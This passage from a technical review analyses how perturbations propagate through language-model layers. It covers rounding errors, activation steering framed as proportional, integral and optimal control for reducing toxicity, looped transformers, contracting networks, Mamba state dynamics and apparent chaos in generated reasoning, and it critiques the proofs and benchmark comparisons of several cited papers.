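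The evidence favours a learned, nonlinear response of the MLP blocks over dilution or an output that is insensitive to the push. It doesn't show that training produced this response because it corrects errors. One reader argued in a comment on the original post that plateaus should appear in any model that represents information linearly and behaves correctly, because many slightly different inputs require the same output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that the plateaus may reflect general robustness, or a tendency to return to the region that natural activations occupy.

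### Rounding errors

The smallest disturbances come from the computer itself. It stores each number with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation, so each layer adds a small w_ℓ of its own. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, pushed the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B by tiny amounts and measured

D(ε) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

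where f gives the final hidden state, v is a direction of length 1 and ε is the size of the push. With exact arithmetic, D would approach the gain of the Jacobian along v as ε shrinks. In practice they found three regimes:

- For the smallest pushes, rounding erases the difference at once. Both runs are identical to the last bit, and D is zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest push without any effect averaged about 9 · 10⁻¹¹ on one prompt, with little dependence on the direction's singular value.
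- For slightly larger pushes, some bits change early in the network, and the two runs then round differently at layer after layer. D becomes enormous and hardly depends on the direction.
- For pushes around 0.1, the real response outweighs the rounding errors, and directions with larger singular values again have larger gains.

Much of the apparent growth in the middle regime, which Islam and colleagues call chaotic, comes from dividing by a tiny number. If the two runs round differently, the measured response is the true response plus a rounding difference ρ, so D contains a term of up to ‖ρ‖/ε. On one set of prompts, the final state of Llama 3.1 8B drifted by at most 0.0001. A drift of 0.0001 would add a million to the gain measured with a push of 10⁻¹⁰, but only 0.001 with a push of 0.1. The same effect explains why Islam and colleagues found a median instability of exactly zero between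 neighbouring pushes but a mean in the millions. Most steps changed nothing, and a few produced a small jump that was divided by a far smaller distance.

The paper's remedy supports this interpretation. For the most sensitive direction on the prompt "The capital of France is", the true gain was 615, but a single measurement gave more than 900. Averaging 100 runs with small random noise added to the input brought the estimate to about 600.

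Rounding errors can thus grow inside a plateau, where gains can exceed 1 as long as the response stays small compared with the jump at the plateau's edge. Even with a gain of 615, a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ would reach only about 0.00006, while the threshold for one pair of directions in the Gemma experiment was a distance of 139. In an ISS bound, the rounding errors belong to the term γ(max_k ‖w_k‖), which doesn't depend on the size of the initial push, ‖e_0‖. The ratio of this term to ‖e_0‖ therefore grows without limit as ‖e_0‖ shrinks, even in a stable system.

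The regimes appear at much larger pushes in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, and at much smaller pushes in 64-bit arithmetic. In a bfloat16 experiment with very small pushes, rounding could therefore look like a plateau, but it can't explain a plateau that extends to 40°.

Such tiny errors can still change the output if two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues constructed a near-tie and shifted the embedding over a fine grid, by up to 10⁻⁸ along each axis. The preferred token changed between neighbouring grid points about 16% of the time. On their ordinary prompts, the top two scores differed by at least 0.5, so a drift of 0.0001 would not change the preferred token. They also suggest that rounding explains failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of cooperating AI agents, but they didn't test any such system.

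## Steering vectors as inputs to the layer dynamics

Activation steering deliberately changes a model's activations, for example to make a language model less toxic without retraining it. Unlike the effects of noise or pruning errors, this change needs to persist through later layers. One can add a steering vector at a single layer or at every layer. Adding one at every layer resembles using a controller to keep correcting a machine, and this approach has led to the most explicit use of ISS on a language model's activations.

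### Computing the vectors

Most steering vectors are differences in means. One collects two sets of prompts that differ in one property, such as polite and toxic text, runs the model on both and averages each set's activations at layer ℓ:

r_ℓ = (mean activation on the desired prompts) − (mean activation on the undesired prompts)

To steer the model on a new prompt, one replaces h_ℓ with h_ℓ + αr_ℓ, where α sets the steering strength. A variant, directional ablation, instead removes the component of h_ℓ along r_ℓ.

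When every layer gets a steering vector, the simplest method is to compute them all from unsteered runs. But a push at layer 5 changes what reaches layer 6, so the vector for layer 6 corrects a difference that has already been partly removed. Suppose each layer applies the same linear map to every prompt. After ℓ pushes of strength α, the remaining difference is (1 − αℓ)r_ℓ, where r_ℓ is the unsteered difference at layer ℓ. With α = 1, the first push removes the whole difference, and by layer 32 the activations have overshot the target by 31 times the unsteered difference. Sequential computation avoids this by steering the first layer, rerunning the prompts, measuring the difference that remains at the second layer, and so on. In the same example, this leaves a difference of (1 − α)^ℓ · r_ℓ.

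### The error equation

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the remaining difference as an error that a controller should bring to zero. They take N pairs of prompts, where pair i has activations x_i⁺ for the desired prompt and x_i⁻ for the undesired one. The pair's error is e_i = x_i⁺ − x_i⁻, and ē_ℓ is the average error at layer ℓ. This error compares different prompts, while the perturbation e_ℓ compares two passes on the same prompt. Before each layer ℓ, they add a single vector u_ℓ to all the undesired activations.

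If J_i is the layer's Jacobian at x_i⁺, then to first order

F_ℓ(x_i⁺) − F_ℓ(x_i⁻ + u_ℓ) ≈ J_i(e_i − u_ℓ)

Averaging over the pairs gives the mean of J_i e_i minus J̄_ℓ u_ℓ, where J̄_ℓ is the average Jacobian. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus a covariance, so

ē_(ℓ+1) = J̄_ℓ ē_ℓ − J̄_ℓ u_ℓ + w_ℓ, with w_ℓ = mean of (J_i − J̄_ℓ)(e_i − ē_ℓ)

For example, suppose two pairs have errors 1 and 3 in a single coordinate, and the layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3. Without steering, the new errors are 1 and 9, with a mean of 5. The average Jacobian times the average error is 2 × 2 = 4, so the disturbance w_ℓ is 1. It comes from using one average Jacobian for prompts that the layer transforms differently, not from outside noise.

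### Proportional control and the error it leaves

A cruise control that opens the throttle in proportion to the missing speed is a proportional controller. On a hill it settles slightly below the set speed, because it needs some shortfall to produce the extra throttle. The equivalent for steering is u_ℓ = κē_ℓ, which gives

ē_(ℓ+1) = (1 − κ)J̄_ℓ ē_ℓ + w_ℓ

Let M be an upper limit on ‖J̄_ℓ‖ over all layers, and let q = M|1 − κ|. If q is below 1, the geometric series gives the ISS bound

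‖ē_ℓ‖ ≤ q^ℓ · ‖ē_0‖ + max_k ‖w_k‖/(1 − q)

If J̄ and w were the same at every layer, the error would settle at (I − (1 − κ)J̄)⁻¹w, which is zero only if w is zero.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves the scalar version for a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over many steps. The controller acts once per step. If each step keeps a fraction γ of the measured quantity and responds to the correction with strength b, a proportional coefficient K_p leaves an error of c/(1 − γ + bK_p). The constant c is zero only if the unsteered process would settle at the target. Raising K_p shrinks the error, but the process is stable only while γ − bK_p lies between −1 and 1. This keeps the denominator below 2, so no stable K_p brings the error below c/2.

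In the layerwise case, the remaining error is less of a problem than it sounds because it is measured just before a correction. At κ = 1, the error equals w and the correction subtracts all of it, so the next layer receives undesired activations whose average is exactly on target.

### What the guarantee owes to the controller

The condition q < 1 requires κ to lie between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M. Nguyen and colleagues don't list M, but it can be inferred from the width of the stability intervals they publish for another coefficient. This gives M ≈ 7.4 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.3 for Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, so κ would have to lie between 0.86 and 1.14 for the 2B model and between 0.77 and 1.23 for the 9B model.

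At κ = 1, q is zero for every network with finite Jacobians, including one that multiplies all perturbations by 1,000 at each layer. The controller moves the average of the undesired activations onto the average of the desired ones before every layer, which leaves no error for the network to amplify. The ISS bound therefore describes the network and the controller together, and the network alone may be unstable. If the controller stopped at layer 10, any remaining error would grow or shrink according to the network's own Jacobians.

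The condition isn't necessary for steering to work either. In a sweep on Gemma-2-2B, Nguyen and colleagues tried κ = 0, where q equals M and the proof gives no bound. Toxicity still fell when they used the controller's other two terms.

### The integral and derivative terms

Their full method, PID steering, adds an integral and a derivative term:

u_ℓ = κē_ℓ + K_i · (ē_0 + … + ē_(ℓ−1)) + K_d · (ē_ℓ − ē_(ℓ−1))

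The integral term, with coefficient K_i, adds up past errors. The sum keeps changing as long as some error remains, so the system can settle only where ē is zero. By then the sum provides a constant push that cancels w. A cruise control with an integral term returns to the set speed on a hill. The derivative term, with coefficient K_d, weakens the push while the error is falling, which limits overshoot.

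In the layerwise setting, the integral term partly moves the error from before each correction to after it. With J̄ = 1 and κ = 1, proportional control leaves an error of w before each correction and zero after it. Once the integral term has settled, the error is zero before each correction and −w after it, because the controller overshoots the target and the next layer's disturbance brings the average back. Which is better depends on whether the activations matter more just before or just after the correction.

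The printed stability proof for the integral term fails because it gives the determinant of a two-by-two comparison matrix as q + MK_i instead of q − MK_i. With the correct sign, the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive K_i, so the resulting bound grows with depth. The proposition itself also fails without further assumptions. For example, suppose every layer maps h to −h, so that M = 1. Setting κ = 1 and K_i = 0.1 satisfies the stated condition, q + MK_i < 1, but the accumulated sum grows by about 9% per layer. The same coefficients would be stable if the layers left h unchanged. Unlike with proportional control at κ = 1, stability under integral control depends on how the layers change a perturbation's direction, which a norm doesn't measure.

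For the same reason, the published intervals for K_i are too wide. They run from −0.1355 to 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B and from −0.23 to 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B, although a negative K_i pushes away from the target in any direction that a layer preserves. The proof for the full controller assumes a stable integral loop, so it has the same problem. According to another theorem, the derivative term reduces the first overshoot. Its proof assumes that the controllers with and without this term have the same error and accumulated sum just before the peak, but the derivative term will already have changed both quantities at earlier layers.

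### A disturbance that depends on the error

An ISS bound is useful if one can limit w without knowing ē. That isn't the case here, for two reasons.

First, the linear approximation leaves out the layer's curvature. Nguyen and colleagues put the missing terms, which grow with the square of ‖e_i − u_ℓ‖, into w. Their appendix argues that these terms stay bounded because the controller keeps the error bounded, but the proof that the error stays bounded assumes a bounded w. A one-dimensional example shows why this matters:

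ē_(ℓ+1) = 0.5ē_ℓ + 0.1 + 0.2ē_ℓ²

Without the squared term, the error would approach 0.2 from any starting point. With it, the error settles near 0.22 if it starts between 0 and 2.28 but grows without limit if it starts higher. A local ISS bound with a stated radius would be valid here, but the paper's global bound would not.

Second, w depends on how far individual prompts are from the average, and applying the same push to every prompt can't reduce those differences. Suppose every layer multiplies errors by 1.1, and two pairs start with errors of 1.5 and 0.5. With κ = 1, the first push subtracts the mean error of 1 and leaves 0.5 and −0.5. The mean error is now zero, so the controller does nothing more. After 32 layers, the individual errors are 10.6 and −10.6. Without steering, the second pair's error would have ended at 10.6, so the controller only changed its sign. In this example w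 stays at zero because both pairs have the same Jacobian. If the Jacobians differed, w could grow along with the individual errors.

### Vectors fixed in advance

A feedback controller measures the current error and responds to it. PID steering does this only on the training prompts, where it computes the vectors u_0, u_1, … one after another. It then adds the same vectors on every new prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) calls the result effectively open-loop, meaning that the vectors don't depend on anything measured during the run.

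The perturbation equation leads to the same conclusion. Take two steered passes on a new prompt, one with some added noise. Both receive the same u_ℓ, so

e_(ℓ+1) = F_ℓ(h_ℓ + u_ℓ + e_ℓ) − F_ℓ(h_ℓ + u_ℓ)

where h_ℓ belongs to the steered pass without noise. The factor 1 − κ no longer appears. Steering may move the activations to a region where the Jacobians differ, but it doesn't otherwise correct the noise. The ISS bound therefore doesn't apply to individual new prompts. It may still apply to the average of many new prompts if they resemble the training set.

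Nguyen and colleagues also classify a method as a proportional controller if it computes all its steering vectors from unsteered runs. Such a method doesn't satisfy u_ℓ = κē_ℓ even on the training prompts, because ē_ℓ in the proof is the error that remains after steering at earlier layers.

### A steady state in a few dozen layers

The argument for the integral term concerns the value at which the error settles, but a language model may run out of layers before the error settles. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their theory with a randomly initialised 150-layer network and a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They report that the error levels off above zero under proportional control, that adding the integral term brings it to zero after a large overshoot, and that the derivative term reduces the overshoot.

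The curves show the dot product of ē_ℓ with the initial error ē_0, so they measure the error only along the direction of ē_0. An error that kept its full length but turned perpendicular to ē_0 would also give zero.

In the sweep on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. We can estimate how much error the integral term leaves at K_i = 0.05 by assuming that J̄ = 1 at every layer, κ = 1, w is constant and the error starts at w. Under these assumptions, 55% of the error remains after 12 layers and 26% after 26 layers, the depth of this model. About 0.03% would remain after 150 layers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) needed a higher K_i when it applied the layerwise method to a 12-layer model that composes music, because the integral term had fewer layers in which to accumulate corrections.

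In a real model, J̄ and w also change from layer to layer, so the controller has to track a moving value. The integral term can lag because its sum still reflects the disturbances of earlier layers.

### The effect on toxicity

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to toxic continuations. The strongest earlier method on Gemma-2-2B was the sequential form of Mean-AcT, which adds difference-in-means vectors at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues later repeated the comparison. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic, with the reported spread over ten runs in the first study and five in the second.

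| Model | Tested by | Unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Nguyen and colleagues | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.51 ± 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Skifstad and colleagues | 4.16 ± 0.54 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.86 ± 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | Nguyen and colleagues | 5.80 | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 0.72 ± 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8B | Skifstad and colleagues | 5.14 ± 0.75 | 0.72 ± 0.23 | 0.70 ± 0.16 |
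| Qwen-2.5-14B | Skifstad and colleagues | 3.26 ± 0.41 | 3.64 ± 0.51 | 3.52 ± 0.55 |

Both methods clearly reduce toxicity in the two smaller models, but the advantage of PID steering over Mean-AcT is much less certain. On Gemma-2-2B, the original difference is 0.17 percentage points, or about two continuations in 1,000. That is about 1.8 standard errors if the spreads are standard deviations over independent runs, and Mean-AcT did better in the second study. On Qwen-2.5-14B, neither method helped.

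Sequential computation matters more in the original data. On Gemma-2-2B, it lowered toxicity under Mean-AcT from 1.12% to 0.68%, which fits the earlier calculation of how pushes from unsteered runs add up. PID steering slightly reduced general ability. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 53.1 to 51.3, and its perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 13.98 to 15.22.

### Feedback during the forward pass

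Skifstad and colleagues built a controller that does measure each new prompt. At every layer, it takes the last token's component along v_ℓ, the difference-in-means vector scaled to length 1, and compares it with a target b_ℓ:

u_ℓ = (b_ℓ − v_ℓᵀh_ℓ) · K_ℓ v_ℓ

The matrix K_ℓ comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from the 1960s that minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors and squared pushes over all layers. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards through the Jacobians, so each K_ℓ depends on how later layers will change the push.

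Recomputing the Jacobians for every prompt would be too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, around the average activations of the desired prompts. To justify this, they compared the most amplified output directions of Jacobians from different prompts at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on related subjects. The Jacobians computed around the average are therefore less accurate for individual prompts in the middle layers, where people often steer.

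Their error bound also shows openly how the error feeds back into itself. Let δ_ℓ be the deviation from the average desired activations, and Φ_(ℓ,k) the product of the corrected Jacobians J − K from layer k to layer ℓ − 1. Then

‖δ_ℓ‖ ≤ ‖Φ_(ℓ,0)‖ ‖δ_0‖ + Σ_k ‖Φ_(ℓ,k+1)‖ (‖ε_k‖ + ½c_k‖δ_k‖²)

where k runs over the layers before ℓ. The mismatch ε_k arises because the average of several trajectories isn't itself a trajectory of the model, and c_k measures curvature. The errors of earlier layers appear on the right-hand side, so the bound guarantees decay only if they are small enough and the corrected Jacobians contract.

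The bound held at every layer in the paper's test on Gemma-2-2B, but the curvature constants were estimated from steered runs of the same kind. The bound also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation δ_ℓ. The paper's steering controller responds only to the component along v_ℓ, so errors in other directions can grow uncorrected.

This controller reduced toxicity to 0.18% ± 0.08 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.12% ± 0.11 on Llama-3-8B. On Gemma-2-2B, the perplexity of the generated text, measured with another model, rose from 8.95 to 12.26, compared with 8.70 under Mean-AcT. Skifstad and colleagues also tested a PID controller that used the same online measurements but no Jacobians. It reduced toxicity only to 0.80% on Gemma-2-2B, which was not clearly better than the stored PID vectors, but on Qwen-2.5-14B it reduced toxicity to 0.60%, compared with 3.52% for the stored vectors.

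### One push at one layer

Single-layer steering adds a vector αv at one layer, and the later layers shrink or amplify it. Over 32 layers, a factor of 0.9 per layer leaves 3% of the original push and a factor of 1.02 leaves 188%, a 55-fold difference. If the same vector is added before each of the 32 layers, the total push at the end is 8.7 times the vector in the first case and 45 times in the second. The difference is only about fivefold because the late additions pass through few layers. Repeated injection therefore makes steering depend less on the network's stability, which also makes it a less useful test of that stability.

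Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied how the effect of a single-layer push depends on α. Their theory uses a simplified model with no layers after the push, in which a fixed matrix turns the activation directly into a score for every token. They assume that this model has learned its training data perfectly. For each token z, let m(z) be the average log probability of z after the desired contexts minus its average after the undesired ones. Steering then changes the probability of z after a context c to

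p_α(z) ∝ p(z | c) · exp(α · m(z))

A token becomes more likely as long as m(z) is above the current average of m. But stronger steering raises that average, so most tokens first gain probability and then lose it. For example, if three tokens have m = 2, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 1%, 10% and 89%, the second peaks at 35% when α is about 2.2. At α = 5 it has fallen to 6%, and the first has risen to 93%.

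The theory also predicts that the model's average loss on ordinary text rises with the square of α for small pushes, so doubling a weak push makes the increase in loss about four times as large. In experiments on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted rise and fall of token probabilities and the increase in loss on both sides of α = 0. The probability that the output expressed the chosen concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases punctuation dominated the output at high strengths and the curve lost that shape. The simplified model can't explain how later layers resist a push, as they do on an activation plateau.

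Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse steering with very large α in real Pre-LN transformers. The skip connections carry the added vector αv to the end of the network, while normalisation keeps what the blocks add bounded however large α becomes. Steering all token positions therefore makes the final normalised activation approach the normalised v as α grows, and the next-token probabilities approach values that don't depend on the prompt. At α = 200, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. The average loss levelled off at large α, as predicted.

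The same argument limits how stable such a model can be. If no block can add a vector longer than B, then n blocks can shorten a perturbation by at most 2nB in total. For instance, when 2nB is 2,000, a perturbation of length 10,000 keeps at least 80% of its length. The model can therefore recover only from perturbations of limited size. This limit holds in every direction, whereas the earlier argument against contraction in Pre-LN models relied on special directions that normalisation ignores.

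## Repeated blocks, recurrent states and generated text

A forward pass ends after a few dozen layers, so almost any network satisfies the textbook definitions of stability over depth. The definitions become meaningful again when a network applies the same map repeatedly. Some language models loop one block of layers, some carry a state from token to token, and every model that generates text feeds its own output back as input.

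A repeated map has the form x_(t+1) = F(x_t). Because there is no last step, continued growth can no longer be absorbed into a large constant C. The map can also have a true fixed point, x* = F(x*), and the eigenvalues of its Jacobian there determine how nearby states behave. If the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) is below 1, nearby states converge to x*. If it is above 1, almost all of them move away. Even when it is below 1, the distance from x* can grow temporarily. The matrix A = [0.5, 2; 0, 0.5] from the earlier example can make a vector 2.1 times as long in one step, but after 32 steps every vector has shrunk to at most about 0.000003% of its original length.

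### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation on a problem without more weights. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), if the prompt enters only as the starting state, a loop with a spectral radius below 1 loses the information in the prompt, and one with a radius above 1 practically never reaches its fixed point.

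The usual solution is input injection, which feeds the prompt back in at every loop: x_(t+1) = F(x_t, c). For example, repeating x → 0.5x sends every prompt to zero, but repeating x → 0.5x + c converges to 2c from any starting point, so different prompts end in different places. Incremental ISS is useful here because it means the input determines the final state, whatever the initial condition, which is the reason D'Amico and colleagues gave for using it with recurrent networks.

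*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports tests of this on 12-layer models with random weights. Without input injection, every configuration was unstable. One seemed to converge because the direction of its activations stopped changing, but the norm of its residual stream had grown so large that each update barely affected the direction. With input injection, most arrangements of the normalisation layers gave stable fixed points, but the arrangement used in Ouro, a family of looped language models, did not.

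Trained models differ in a similar way. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* (2026) compares the Lyapunov exponents of two looped language models, Ouro-1.4B and Huginn-0125. Ouro is mildly chaotic, and its measured exponents rule out convergence, while Huginn converges in all dimensions. In both models, large contributions from different sublayers nearly cancel. Ouro spreads expansion and compression over 25 sublayers. In Huginn, the cancellation is between the adapter that injects the input and the first block of the loop.

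When contributions to an exponent nearly cancel, a small change in one of them can flip the exponent's sign. If one part of the loop contributes 5.0 and another −5.1, the sum is −0.1, and a 4% increase in the first contribution makes it positive. Despite this sensitivity, the study found no sign of switching between convergence and chaos across eight training checkpoints of Huginn. The regime appeared early and persisted.

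*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that Huginn converges. The relative change in Huginn's attention keys (the vectors that attention compares with each token's query) fell steadily from 0.54 between early loops to 0.014 between late ones. In a looped network, this kind of measurement also tests contraction, because x_(t+1) − x_t is the gap after t steps between two runs of the same map, one started from x_0 and the other from x_1. However, this gives only one pair of runs per prompt, and they start close to the model's normal path.

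*Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) reports that some trained loops never settle, and that whether a loop settles depends strongly on its initial weights. Even when a loop converges exponentially on every problem, convergence times vary so much between problems that their distribution has a power-law tail. The average convergence rate would then be a poor guide to how many iterations the hardest problems need.

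### Positive exponents in models that work

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, trained loops that contain attention but no MLP blocks, causal mask or positional encoding, mostly to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each loop adds the input C again and normalises the whole state:

X_(t+1) = RMSNorm(X_t + η · (C + attention(X_t)))

where η is a step size. The most accurate models had a largest exponent slightly above zero, at about 0.1. At that rate, the most sensitive perturbation grows by about 11% per loop. Tomihari and Karakida found similar exponents in a language-modelling task.

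They compared these models with versions of attention that have an energy function, which is a Lyapunov function for the state itself. For a single head with query–key matrix M, the energy is

E = −Σ exp(β · x_iᵀ M x_j)

summed over all pairs of tokens, with β a positive constant. In continuous time, and with tokens of fixed length, E never rises if the value matrix equals the symmetric part of M (and the starting tokens meet a further condition). The models with an energy function had negative exponents, as one would expect, but they were less accurate.

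This comparison can't show that a positive exponent helps, because the energy function also restricts the weights. A penalty that pushed multi-head models towards symmetric value matrices made them more convergent and less accurate, but the drop in accuracy could come from either the convergence or the restriction on the weights. Another penalty, which kept the largest singular value of each weight matrix near 1, improved accuracy.

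A model with a positive exponent can still work for two reasons. First, the growth may be too slow to matter. With an exponent of 0.1 per loop, a perturbation grows fivefold over the 16 loops used in training, and a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ would need about 160 loops to reach a size of 1. Second, the expanding directions may not affect the answer. For example, one coordinate might follow x → 0.5x + 0.5a and settle at the correct answer a, while another follows the chaotic rule y → 4y(1 − y). The largest exponent is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but an output that depends only on x stays correct. Finding out whether chaos in Ouro is harmful would require measuring how much its next-token probabilities change as the loops continue.

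### Networks that contract by construction

An equilibrium model doesn't have a fixed number of loops. Its output is the fixed point z* of z = f(z, c), which a numerical solver finds for each input c. In general there may be no such point, or several. If f shrinks differences in z by a factor ρ < 1 and stretches differences in c by at most K, then exactly one fixed point exists, repeated application of f reaches it from any start, and

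‖z* − z*′‖ ≤ K‖c − c′‖/(1 − ρ)

for any two inputs c and c′. This is a global guarantee of the kind that nobody has for the layers of an ordinary transformer.

The designer has to choose weights that make f contract. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, give conditions for networks of the form x_(k+1) = Ψ(Wx_k + Bu), where u is the input and Ψ acts on each entry separately with a slope between 0 and 1, as ReLU and tanh do. The network contracts by ρ per step if there are a positive definite matrix P and a positive diagonal matrix Q for which

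[−ρ²P, WᵀQ; QW, P − 2Q]

has no positive eigenvalue. To see why, let e be the gap between two states, g = We the gap between the arguments of Ψ, and d the gap between its outputs. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, each entry satisfies d_i(g_i − d_i) ≥ 0. The matrix condition states that

dᵀPd − ρ²eᵀPe ≤ −2dᵀQ(g − d)

and the right-hand side can't be positive. The new gap is d, so the length √(eᵀPe) shrinks by at least the factor ρ. This metric is the same at every step, so the trick of hiding growth in a changing metric isn't available.

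An equilibrium model can use a larger set of weights because its output depends only on the fixed point, not on how the fixed point is computed. The differential equation dx/dt = −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu) has the same fixed points as the original map, and more weight matrices pass the contraction test in continuous time than in discrete time. For a single neuron, W must lie between −1 and 1 to pass the discrete-time test, but it only has to be below 1 to pass the continuous-time test. At W = −5, repeatedly applying the original map may overshoot further each time, but Euler steps of length 0.25 converge because each step multiplies the gap between any two states by a factor between −0.5 and 0.75.

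Contraction makes a network less flexible because it can't hold two stable states for the same input. With W = 2, Ψ = tanh and u = 0, the single neuron has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96, so its final state depends on which side of zero it started on. Any weight that satisfies the contraction condition removes this memory. The condition also limits how steeply the fixed point can change with the input. Gokhale and colleagues recover some flexibility by making W depend on the input while keeping it within the set of allowed matrices. They report competitive accuracy with fewer parameters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image benchmarks. Their conditions don't cover attention, because it isn't an entry-by-entry function.

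Such conditions can also exclude networks that would converge. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with an eight-dimensional loop built from a random matrix and tanh. A bound based on the matrix norm guarantees convergence for gains below 0.117, but the loop converged at gains up to 0.25 and first failed to converge at 0.30. The bound uses tanh's steepest slope everywhere, but the slope near the fixed point is smaller.

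### State carried from token to token

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that summarises earlier text in a state of fixed size. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2025), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that its recurrent dynamics are stable. The form of the update makes this plausible. In each layer, the state s_t after token t is

s_t = exp(Δ_t A) · s_(t−1) + B_t x_t

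where x_t is the layer's input at that token, A is a diagonal matrix with negative entries, and the layer computes the positive step Δ_t and the matrix B_t from x_t. If two runs receive the same inputs but start from different states, the input terms cancel, and each coordinate of the gap shrinks by a factor between 0 and 1. The length of the gap is therefore a Lyapunov function that never rises.

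The gap may still shrink very slowly. When A has an entry of −1 and Δ_t is 1, that coordinate of the gap shrinks to 37% of its size with each token. When Δ_t is 0.0001, it still has 90% of its size after 1,000 tokens. Mamba needs such small steps to retain information across long texts, so its design guarantees that old errors don't grow, but not that they fade at a useful rate. The argument also assumes identical inputs. Changing x_t also changes Δ_t and B_t, so the input terms no longer cancel.

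A network can therefore be stable over tokens but unstable over depth, or the reverse. In a stack where every layer follows s_t = 0.5s_(t−1) + x_t and passes 3s_t to the next layer as its input, an error in any layer's state halves with each token. But an error in the first layer's input triples at every layer, and after 32 layers it is nearly two quadrillion times as large. If 0.5 is replaced by 1.1 and 3 by 0.1, errors shrink tenfold per layer but grow by 10% per token.

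Halloran and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba models and transformers with reduced numerical precision and with methods that update only a few parameters. The Mamba models stayed close to their full-precision counterparts, while the transformers sometimes diverged drastically from theirs. The researchers attribute the difference to Mamba's stable recurrence. That may be right, but fine-tuning changes the weights of many layers, and a bound on the effect of a changed state in one layer doesn't cover those changes.

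### Perturbations in generated reasoning

Text generation repeats the whole forward pass, with a context that grows by one token each time. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so that any difference between two runs had to come from their perturbation or from the computer's arithmetic.

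They first measured the parts of the network separately:

| Component | Finding | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Largest gain above 1 in every layer, growing roughly as the square root of the number of tokens | Expands perturbations |
| MLP | Largest gain above 1 in every layer, and average gain above 1 in all but the first few | Expands perturbations |
| Normalisation | Removes the component along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's size | Counteracts the expansion |
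| Residual connection | Adds the incoming perturbation back unchanged | Keeps perturbations alive |

The table doesn't give the gain of a complete layer, because the gains of parts don't simply multiply and normalisation can enlarge a perturbation when activations are small. Jaca and colleagues also argue that the averaging step in attention can mix perturbations but not stretch them, apart from the effect of the value and output weights. This is true of each token separately, but the total perturbation across the sequence can become √n times as long when all n tokens attend to the same one. Averaging alone could therefore explain the square-root growth they measured.

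As a small push passed through complete layers, it grew quickly at first, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The response in the middle was almost exactly proportional to the push, so the model behaved nearly linearly at this scale within a single forward pass.

During generation, by contrast, a slightly perturbed run at first chose the same tokens as the original in about 90% of pairs, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the two runs had different contexts, and the distance grew over a few tokens before levelling off.

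### Why the usual exponent doesn't apply

Farid defines the generation-time exponent through the product of the Jacobians of successive steps and correctly states that nobody has measured it for language models. His overview table also correctly lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues. Their July study measured the number of tokens before two runs first differ and fitted exponential curves to the distance between the runs. The fits were generally poor because the distance jumps, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest exponent.

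The difficulty is in the definition as well as the data. A small change in the scores usually leaves the most likely token the same, so the derivative of the next input with respect to the scores is zero, except at an exact tie, where it doesn't exist. For any given number of tokens, a small enough perturbation changes none of them unless there is an exact tie. The perturbed prompt can still affect later hidden states directly through attention, but this is the model's sensitivity on a fixed text, without feedback.

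A large enough push changes a token, and the apparent growth then depends on the size of the push. If the distance jumps from 0.0001 to 1, its natural logarithm rises by 9.2. If the same token changes after a push that produced a distance of only 0.00001, the logarithm rises by 11.5. The measured growth therefore doesn't approach a limit as the push shrinks, as a Lyapunov exponent should.

The time until the first different token is better defined, but it isn't necessarily a sign of chaos. Suppose the push always changes the scores by about the same small amount, and each token has a 1% chance of being close enough to a tie to change. The first difference would appear after 100 tokens on average. Halving the push would roughly halve the chance and add about 100 tokens to that average. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1 per token, halving the push would add only about 7 tokens. Varying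 the size of the push could therefore distinguish steady exponential growth from a constant disturbance that changes a token only when the scores are nearly tied.

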